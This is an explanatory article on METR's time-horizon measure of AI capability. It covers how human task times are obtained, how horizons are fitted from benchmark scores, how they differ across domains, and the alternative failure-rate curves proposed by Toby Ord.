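# AI time horizons outside software engineering: how they are measured, how far they differ and how fast they grow

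## What a time horizon is, and the attempt to measure it outside software

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the system completes with a set probability, usually 50%. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 70% may rank one system above another, but it gives little idea of what either could do at work. The paper therefore measured capability in human working time, which has a clear meaning outside the test.

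### The terms

Most of the systems tested are agents, which are AI models that developers have set up to take many actions in a row with tools such as a browser or a command line. They are judged against human completion time, the measured or estimated time a suitably skilled person takes to do a task. METR measures this time for most of its software tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours).

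Suppose, with invented figures, that an experienced clerk needs 5 minutes to fill in an expense claim, an hour to reconcile a month of receipts and two working days (16 hours) to prepare the annual accounts. An agent attempts twenty jobs of each kind and gets 18 of the claims, 10 of the reconciliations and 2 of the accounts right. Its 50% time horizon is one hour, because it succeeds on half of the jobs that take the clerk an hour. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because the agent is more reliable on jobs that take the clerk less time. A smooth S-shaped curve through these results crosses 80% at about 12 minutes. If the best agent available seven months later succeeds on half of the jobs that take the clerk two hours, the 50% horizon has a doubling time of seven months.

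METR does the same with a larger set of tasks. It runs each agent six times on every task, has reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve (the S-shaped curve from the example) to the results. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a 50% or 80% success rate.

A long task, in this sense, has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

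### The trend on software tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons from METR's chart, which rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks on which models did worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Press coverage of the update gives a doubling time of about 3.6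 months and says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits both figures to The Information. Over a year, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over 3, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10.

The two doubling times cover different periods and different tasks, so faster progress explains only part of the gap between them. In January 2026 METR had already enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the horizons again. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 109 days for models since 2024 on the old tasks. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than 89 days, but this does not establish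 that growth slowed during 2026, because changing the tasks alone had moved the estimate by 20 days.

Estimates of a model's time horizon are less certain than estimates of how fast time horizons grow. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left little evidence for an upper limit. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. From May 2026, its chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

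*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, examines how errors in the human times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation, largely because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, so the doubling time could be wrong if, for example, METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

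### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a human, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go where a person would write and revise.

A time horizon also does not mean that the agent succeeds on every shorter task, or has an even chance on each task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time to be about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

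A time horizon also does not measure the share of jobs AI could do, and an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI could take over a working day. METR's testers start each task without prior context, much as a new employee or a freelancer would, and its tasks are self-contained, with results that a computer can check. An established employee draws on past conversations and knowledge of the firm's systems, deals with other people, and often produces work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

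Figures from inside AI companies give some idea of how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026, November edition) reports that agents' estimated success on the company's research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. The October figures would imply a 50% time horizon of roughly two or three hours, whereas the press reported a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks the following month. The writer Ramez Naam finds a larger gap at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He estimates that AI reaches that rate on real tasks that take a human about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from the benchmark trend are 41 and 33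 times longer, respectively.

Part of that gap comes from whose hours are counted. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in a field may be as much as ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer whose hours define METR's scale. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. He also extrapolated his benchmark figure from a general capability index, so the multiples are rough. The direction of the gap agrees with OpenAI's own numbers and with what METR expected for tasks chosen because they can be scored cleanly.

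### Why a software measure left a question open

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. There are reasons to suspect that AI does unusually well in these fields. A computer can run a program and check whether it works, so software is well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for each success. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that this training has driven gains in two areas, coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

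The seven-month doubling in the March 2025 trend might therefore hold for AI progress in general, in which case a field where AI lagged badly would follow the same path some years later, or it might hold only for software. Forecasts of AI's economic effect depend heavily on which is right. So do forecasts of when AI could take over AI research, since that date would depend on the last of the necessary skills that AI acquires. METR could say that AI was better at some kinds of task than others, but it had no measurements in comparable units to show by how much, or whether the weak areas were catching up.

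### The comparison of July 2025

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR tried to measure time horizons outside software. Timing skilled people on new tasks is slow and expensive, so METR based its main estimates on nine existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. Each benchmark needed tasks whose length for people could be estimated, and public scores for many frontier models, meaning models whose results were the best yet when they came out. METR estimated horizons from the scores and task lengths by fitting much the same logistic curve as before.

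METR then applied a further test to benchmarks with sufficiently detailed results. A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, so METR measured how doubling the task length changed the odds of failure (the ratio of failures to successes). It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if doubling the length multiplied those odds by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. This test excluded questions about videos, although models answered more than half of them correctly even when the videos were an hour long.

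The domains included graduate-level science questions, mathematics contests, programming contests, and operating a desktop computer or web browser. METR also included Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. It had road data for this system instead of a benchmark, so it needed a separate method.

On software, mathematics, programming contests and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's system improved far more slowly, doubling its horizon in about 20 months.

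A short horizon can become a long one within a few years if it doubles quickly. Fiftyfold growth takes between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, the computer-use horizon would grow fiftyfold in just under two years, which fits METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind the leading group. At the pace of Tesla's system, the same growth would take more than nine years. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, and concluded that even where AI could replace people only for seconds or minutes at a time, horizons of days to weeks might follow within five years.

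That projection has little evidence behind it where it matters most, in domains with short horizons. Computer use was the only one, so METR could not tell whether other weak areas would catch up or stagnate. The choice of benchmarks may also have made the trend look faster than it is. Researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and tasks that are cheap to run and score are easy to train on. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, require skills that hardly appear in any of the nine benchmarks.

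All of these numbers describe models released up to spring 2025, when the software horizon was a little under two hours. If the reported working-week horizon of November 2026 is right, the software horizon has since grown about twentyfold, and the 50 to 200 minutes of the leading group and the minutes of computer use no longer describe current systems. METR called the result for each individual benchmark fairly noisy. Much of the noise came from the estimates of how long the tasks take people, because for many of the benchmarks nobody had timed people on the full set of tasks.

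## Finding human completion times when nobody was timed

Many benchmarks were built to test whether an AI gets the answer right, so their designers had no reason to record how long a person would need. METR had to find human completion times elsewhere for its July 2025 comparison, sometimes from good evidence and sometimes from little more than a guess.

### Sources of human times, from best to worst

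The best source of human completion times is a baseline, a timed attempt by a person at the same task the AI faces. It captures delays that are hard to foresee, such as an hour lost on the wrong approach, and it shows how many people fail. Baselines take a lot of work to collect. METR has spent several researcher-years on timings for its longer software tasks, and the set is still incomplete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that each of METR's 228 tasks typically had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid time and used an expert's estimate. METR reported in July 2025 that about 24 of its 170 task times, or 14%, were estimates, so the share seems to have grown as METR added longer tasks.

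In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and had only about three successful attempts per task. He adds that hourly pay rewards slow work. But METR also paid bonuses for success and for the fastest time. On a task that takes four hours on average, a tester on $75 an hour would earn another $75 by working an hour longer, but could lose a $300 bonus for finishing first. The objection to the sample is harder to answer, because three people from one network may be unusually fast or slow.

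Even when the timings are good, the human completion time depends on how they are averaged and who was timed. METR (2026) estimates that using the arithmetic mean of successful times instead of the geometric mean would make its human times about 25% longer. Top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would have finished sooner than METR's testers did.

Some benchmarks include recordings of a person doing the tasks. A recording's length gives a measured completion time, but usually for only one person, who may have known the steps in advance.

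Expert reviewers can also note how long a task took them. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, includes times from two experts per question, and METR took the mean. The experts know the field, but with only two times per question, one slow reader can shift the mean a good deal. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, OpenAI collected estimates of how long an engineer who knew the code would need. Kwa, West and colleagues found a shorter doubling time on this benchmark than on METR's own tasks, and they thought the estimated times were the reason.

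GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work products from a range of occupations, uses times that professionals reported for their own work. Self-reports make it affordable to cover jobs that last for days. But people may forget false starts, or count preparation that the AI can skip because the task files already contain the results.

A researcher can also time himself. Thomas Kwa, first author of the March 2025 paper, did this for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems at five levels of difficulty. He built a small app and worked through practice problems without a calculator until he had four examples at each level. He got 24 of 28 right. These are real timings, but they come from one former contestant who had taken the national olympiad three times.

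Time limits and rules of thumb are the weakest sources. A contest's time limit covers all the problems together, so the researcher has to guess how contestants divide it. For easy, medium and hard programming contest problems, METR used typical times that Kwa remembered from preparing for job interviews.

The table lists the source METR used for each benchmark, for its own software tasks and for Tesla's driver-assistance system. The last column shows where METR lengthened the times to allow for people who fail.

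| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of human times | Corrected for human failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Software and research | Timed attempts; estimates for about 24 of 170 tasks | No |
| WebArena | Using websites | Published recordings of people doing the tasks | No |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations | Yes |
| RLBench | Handling objects with a robot arm | Length of the demonstrations for 18 tasks | No |
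| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Mean of two experts' time notes | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | Estimates collected by OpenAI | No |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Kwa's timings of himself on a sample | Yes |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Contest time limit and an assumed spread | Yes |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Rule of thumb for three levels of difficulty | No |
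| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video | No |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Driving | Distance at assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways | No |

In a comment on the website of Transformer, which published his article, Witkin complains that many of the times in this comparison were "guesstimated by task annotators". That is a fair description of the SWE-bench Verified times. The AIME and LiveCodeBench times are less well supported, since they come from one researcher's assumptions and memory.

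### Asking language models for the times

A language model can estimate a time for any task at almost no cost. METR tried this in 2026 to find out how much human work went into each improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a community project whose members compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 for estimates. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed.

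METR called the figure very uncertain. The contributors were recalling their hours, so the agreement shows only that the model came close to what experienced people believed. The contributors also said they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, and an estimate based on the finished improvement could easily leave that time out.

A second attempt in 2026 went less well. The developer of a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks could not afford to time people, so he asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach each of five scores. The models' answers sometimes differed from each other by more than a factor of ten. Before seeing them, he had written down his own estimates for three of the tasks. These were about a third of the models' estimates for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. Nobody had measured the true times,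 so his estimates may have been the wrong ones, but he was fairly sure that the models had overestimated the longest jobs.

The doubling time was 4.8 months with the models' estimates and 5.7 months after he adjusted them to match his own. The adjustment shortened the horizons by a factor of three to eight.

### Correcting for people who fail

If only successful attempts count, hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose that one person in four can solve a puzzle, and that each solver needs ten minutes. By the solvers' times alone, the puzzle is as long as a form that anybody can fill in within ten minutes. METR's correction asks how much time people would spend in total if they were picked at random, one after another, until one of them succeeded. With a success rate of p, an average of (1 − p) / p people fail before the first success, which gives:

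expected time = time of a successful attempt + time of a failed attempt × (1 − p) / p

When failed attempts last as long as successful ones, this reduces to the time divided by the success rate. The puzzle then counts as a 40-minute task, because on average three people each spend ten minutes failing before a fourth solves it in ten. If those who fail give up after two minutes, the total is only 16 minutes. Dividing by the success rate therefore overstates the length of tasks that people abandon early.

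METR applied the correction to three benchmarks. For OSWorld, it divided all the times by the overall human success rate of 72%, which increased each time by 38%. For MATH, it used Kwa's own success rate at each level. This adjustment is rough because there were only five or six problems per level. One mistake in five problems lowers the success rate to 80% and makes every problem at that level count as 25% longer.

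METR did not correct its software task times for failed attempts. It found that many testers had failed because they lacked the expertise or had not tried hard, and it did not think such failures meant a task was harder for AI. It acknowledged that this may make the software horizons too short compared with those in other domains. ErnestScribbler found an increase of 28 to 47% from counting failed attempts, which suggests that the effect is small compared with the gap between software and computer use.

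*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The result depends heavily on how often the testers failed, and it counts failures that METR attributes to a lack of expertise or effort.

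### The AIME contest, step by step

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) gives strong school students in the United States three hours for 15 questions. METR's comparison used Mock AIME, a set of practice papers in the same format, and had no timings for it.

Kwa first divided the three hours among the questions. He assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and that each takes the same percentage longer than the one before it, which works out to about 12%. For the total to be 180 minutes, the first question has to take about 4.8 minutes and the last about 24.

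He then assumed success rates for a contestant who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right, which would place them among the top 250 or so in the country. The rates run from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. Dividing each question's time by its success rate gives 4.9 minutes for the first question and about 240 minutes for the last.

This correction raises the estimated time for the last question from five to 49 times that of the first. Most of the spread comes from the assumed 10%. At 20%, the last question would take two hours, and at 5% it would take eight.

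The 240-minute figure for a question in a three-hour contest is the combined effort of ten contestants who each spend 24 minutes on it, nine of whom fail. A single contestant with unlimited time might solve the question in one hour, or never. By contrast, a four-hour software task on METR's scale is usually one that somebody finished after about four hours of work.

The choice of reference person matters as much as the time limit. METR notes that the times would be shorter for top contestants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a top contestant always solves the first question and solves the last one 80% of the time. The first question still takes 4.8 minutes, but the last now takes 30 minutes, only about six times as long.

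Suppose the best AI systems took 18 months to go from a 50% chance of solving the first question to a 50% chance of solving the last. On METR's scale, their horizon would have doubled 5.6 times, or once every 3.2 months. On the top contestant's scale, it would have doubled 2.6 times, or once every 6.8 months, even though the AI systems gave the same answers. A top contestant would also work faster on every question, but a speedup by the same factor on all of them would not change the doubling time.

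METR chose a contestant who scores 10 because that level roughly matches the human baseline in its other benchmarks. This is reasonable for comparing domains, but it strongly affects the estimated growth rate in this one.

### How much wrong times matter

Overestimating or underestimating every task's time by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If an AI's measured horizon rises from 10 to 20 to 40 minutes at six-month intervals, but people need only half the recorded times, the true horizons are 5, 10 and 20 minutes, and the doubling time is still six months. Random errors also matter little, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel over many tasks.

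METR's method treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis included the uncertainty from the small number of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed, which made the confidence intervals around the horizons only 14% wider. The 2.3-fold shift in the same reanalysis came from assuming a systematic error.

A proportional error that grows with task length changes the measured doubling time. Suppose the recorded time is correct for a one-minute task, twice the true time for a ten-minute task, four times the true time for a 100-minute task, and so on. A true doubling time of seven months would then appear as 5.4 months. The language models' estimates for the machine-learning tasks may have had this kind of error, because they exceeded the developer's estimates by more at higher scores.

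Errors in estimated completion times distort the doubling time less when tasks vary widely in length. METR points out that its software tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Recording the longest tasks at twice their true length would add one doubling to the 13 and change the doubling time by about 8%. In a contest whose longest question takes five times as long as its shortest, the range is only 2.3 doublings, so a twofold error in the longest question's time would equal almost half of it.

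The software trend has much less of this protection over short periods. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it also changed the human times for 26 of them. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. The doubling time since 2019 held steady, partly because METR kept its earlier estimates for the oldest models.

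Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated times of its longest tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. METR's January figures give a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, so the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. If errors in the long tasks' estimated times had made the later figure twice what it should be, the doubling time would be about 6.4 months, close to the older trend of seven.

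## Calculating a time horizon from published benchmark scores

Once every task has a human completion time, the rest of METR's July 2025 calculation needs only published AI scores. METR first allowed for answers a model could get right by guessing. It then found the time horizon that best fit each model's results, and finally drew a trend line through the horizons of the frontier models. METR did the second step in one of two ways, because some benchmarks have published results for each task or difficulty level, while others have only one overall percentage per model.

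### The formula

METR assumed that a model's chance of success on a task follows this curve:

success probability = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, β is the slope and c is the chance of guessing the right answer. The difference log2 h − log2 t is the number of doublings from t to h. For example, a 15-minute task is two doublings below a one-hour horizon. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, to the power x.

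When guessing is impossible, c is zero. A task exactly as long as the horizon then has a success probability of 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, which is how the time horizon is defined. Each further doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e to the power β. With β = 0.6 that factor is 1.82, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. With β = 1 the factor is 2.72, and the same model succeeds on 27% and 12%. It also does better on tasks shorter than an hour, because a steeper curve separates the tasks a model can do from those it cannot more sharply. (METR's threshold of 1.28 for leaving out a benchmark corresponds to a β of 0.25.)

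The value of β depends on the base of the logarithm. METR's technical note of March 2026 uses natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes about 0.87.

### Removing lucky guesses

A model can get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The term c sets the minimum probability of success to the chance of a correct guess, which is 1/n for a question with n answer choices and 1/1000 for the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The correction makes a considerable difference for four-option questions but hardly any for the AIME.

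The share of questions that a model can answer without luck is (score − c) / (1 − c), where c is the score expected from random guessing. A score of 62.5% on four-option questions becomes (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 50%, so the horizon on such a benchmark is the task length at which the model gets 62.5% of answers right. Without the correction, a model that picked answers at random would score 25% and appear to have a horizon of about 50 seconds if the questions took people 1, 4 and 16 minutes.

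The correction assumes that a model either solves the question or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others will score 50%, and the formula will count a third of its answers as solved, even though the model has only partial knowledge.

### With detailed results

Where a benchmark had results for each task or difficulty level, METR fitted h and β together by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

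Suppose a model solves a 1-minute task and a 4-minute task but fails a 16-minute task. With β = 0.6 and a trial horizon of 8 minutes, the formula gives success probabilities of 86%, 65% and 35%. The probability of two successes followed by a failure is 0.86 × 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.36. With a trial horizon of 2 minutes it is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.86, or 0.20, so 8 minutes fits better. A computer tries many combinations of h and β and keeps the one that makes the observed results most probable. If a benchmark reports only success rates for easy, medium and hard problems, each level can be treated as a group of tasks of the same length.

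Three attempts are too few to estimate the slope. In this example a steeper curve always fits better, because it brings the predicted probability of success closer to 1 on the two short tasks and closer to 0 on the long one. The best β would be infinite, and the horizon could lie anywhere between 4 and 16 minutes. To estimate a slope, we need the model to fail some tasks that are shorter than others it solves.

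METR's software suite has far more data. As of March 2026, it had about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR typically ran each model eight times per task. METR divided each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counted as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, METR redrew families, tasks and attempts at random many times and repeated the fit each time. The intervals often extended to half and twice the estimate.

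The fit treats repeated runs on the same task as independent. Nguyen and Fithian say this assumption is certainly wrong, though it does not necessarily make the fitted curve wrong. GPT-5 always solved some tasks of a given length and never solved others, so eight runs on one task give much less information than one run on each of eight tasks.

### How the slope can mislead

Even with this much data, the slope can distort the horizon. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, by counting all its attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

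Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, on which the logistic curve predicts nearly certain success. These failures flattened the fitted slope. A flatter slope lowers the predicted success rate on easy tasks and raises it on hard ones, which lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β, which flattened the slopes. Removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

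Inaccurate human times can also lengthen the horizons of the strongest models. In a set of noisy estimates, the highest ones are likely to be too high, so METR's longest tasks probably take less time than recorded. METR simulated the effect by adding more noise to the times and extrapolating to no noise. This suggested that the 50% horizons of frontier models should be about 30% shorter, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

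One way to limit such problems is to give all models the same slope. METR compared this with separate slopes by hiding a model's results on one family of tasks, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the hidden results. The shared slope gave the best predictions of all the methods METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11.

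These results lend some support to the July 2025 method, which assumes a slope for models that have only an overall score. But the tests compared models on the same software tasks, and a slope that suits different models on those tasks may not suit other tasks, such as mathematics problems or visits to websites.

### With one overall score

A single percentage cannot determine both h and β, so METR assumed β = 0.6, the average on its software suite, and searched for the h that reproduced the published score. Starting from a trial horizon, METR calculated the probability of success on every task and averaged the results. If the average is below the published score, the trial horizon is too short. The average always rises with h, so only one horizon matches the score.

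This method lacks only a measured slope. If the slope is fixed, guessing is impossible and all tasks carry the same weight, maximum likelihood also gives the horizon at which the average predicted score equals the actual score. With β = 0.6, both methods give a horizon of about 11 minutes for the model that solved two of the three tasks above.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes, and guessing is impossible. A model with a 4-minute horizon has success probabilities of 77%, 50% and 23%, which average 50%. The table shows the horizons for this and other scores, first with METR's assumed slope and then with a steeper one.

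| Overall score | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 50% | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 70% | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 76 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 60 minutes |

At 50% the slope makes no difference in this example, and at 70% it makes little. At 90%, the horizon with the flatter slope is more than twice as long. Both figures are also far longer than the longest task in the benchmark, which takes people 16 minutes. The model has never attempted a 76-minute task, so that figure depends on assuming that its success rate would keep falling along the same curve.

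Horizons calculated from high scores are also sensitive to small changes in the score. Going from 90% to 95% multiplies the horizon by 2.5 if β is 0.6. A few questions with wrong answer keys could therefore make a strong model's horizon much too short, and a few leaked answers in the training data could make it much too long. Very low scores have the same problem, because a few lucky successes can change the horizon from 10 seconds to 30.

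METR tested the rough method on its software suite, for which it also had detailed results. The horizons calculated from overall scores were within a factor of two of those from the full calculation, and usually within 25%. That error is small compared with the 40- to 100-fold gap between computer use and the leading domains.

But this test favoured the rough method, because the assumed slope is the average on the same suite. The suite's tasks also range from seconds to many hours, so a model could score well and still fail many of the longer ones. On LiveCodeBench and the AIME, the rough method gave faster growth than the full one, as it would if the true slope on those benchmarks were above 0.6. In the three-task example, a rise in score from 50% to 90% is 4.3 doublings at β = 0.6 and 3.1 at β = 1. If that rise took a year, the doubling time would be 2.8 months at β = 0.6 and 3.9 months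 at β = 1.

### Drawing the trend line

METR used only frontier models for the trend, to track the best available performance. It plotted their horizons against their release dates on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, so growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.

METR fitted a linear spline (straight segments joined end to end) rather than a single straight line, so the growth rate could change between segments. It took the doubling time only from the part of the line within the benchmark's range of task lengths.

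Suppose four frontier models, released six months apart, score 10%, 38%, 62% and 90% on the three-task benchmark. With β = 0.6, their horizons are 13 seconds, 2 minutes, 8 minutes and 76 minutes. Between the second and third models, the horizon doubles twice, or once every three months. In the first and last intervals it doubles a little over three times, or once every 1.8 months, although the scores rise by about the same amount in each interval. Over the full 18 months, the doubling time averages 2.1 months.

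Only the second and third models have horizons within the tasks' range of 1 to 16 minutes, so METR's rule would use only those two, giving a doubling time of three months. The rule reduces the influence of the assumed slope but does not remove it. With β = 1, the doubling time would be 3.8 months between those two models and 2.6 months for the outer steps.

The rule also limits how long a benchmark remains useful. Once the best models' horizons pass its longest tasks, later models add nothing reliable to the trend, however high their scores. This limit applies even to METR's software suite. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the fall came from removing a few long machine-learning tasks on which the model had scored unusually high. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any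 of the public tasks, and METR took the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that a model's release date plays no part in calculating its horizon, so the exponential growth on the chart is an observation, not a result of the fitting method. On software tasks, METR found that an exponential trend fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one (a hyperbolic trend speeds up towards infinity at a fixed date). METR decided against an S-shaped trend, which eventually levels off, because it had seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. After changing its tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) found that the software horizons followed an exponential trend slightly less closely than before.

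### A constant rate of failure

The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and other curves fit the data about as well. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler one in 2025. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work that a task would take a person. This gives:

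success probability = 2^(−t/h)

The time horizon then works like a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, and an agent that fails one step fails the whole task. If that is right, agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The curve also has only one unknown, the horizon, while the logistic curve needs a slope as well.

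The two curves differ most on long tasks. The table compares them for an agent with a one-hour horizon, using β = 0.6 for the logistic curve.

| Human completion time | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon under Ord's curve, and a fifth under a logistic curve with β = 0.6. Ord considered the difference from his prediction to be within the noise. He judged by eye that his curve fitted six agents' results about as well as METR's did, and called for a formal statistical test.

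If agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task and their time horizons double every seven months, they would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after reaching 50%, and 99% about four years after reaching 50%.

Ord noticed that people did not follow his curve. The human testers in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, about 6% would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. People may be better than AI models at correcting their mistakes. The testers may also have differed in ability. If weaker testers fail early, the group's success rate falls more slowly than a single half-life would predict, even if each person fails at a constant rate.

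*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, that sets whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower k means that failure becomes less likely as the work goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and the human testers had about 0.37. Agents therefore do better on long tasks than Ord's earlier constant-rate curve predicted, and worse on short ones. If an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the person would be more likely to succeed at very long tasks.

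The finding does not rule out Ord's original explanation. He noted in 2025 that some tasks may carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others. The failure rate across a set of tasks would then fall with length even if it were constant within each task.

### How much the choice of curve matters

The data cannot show which curve is right for very reliable performance. Ord reports that the logistic curve fits METR's results slightly better than the Weibull curve. The Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

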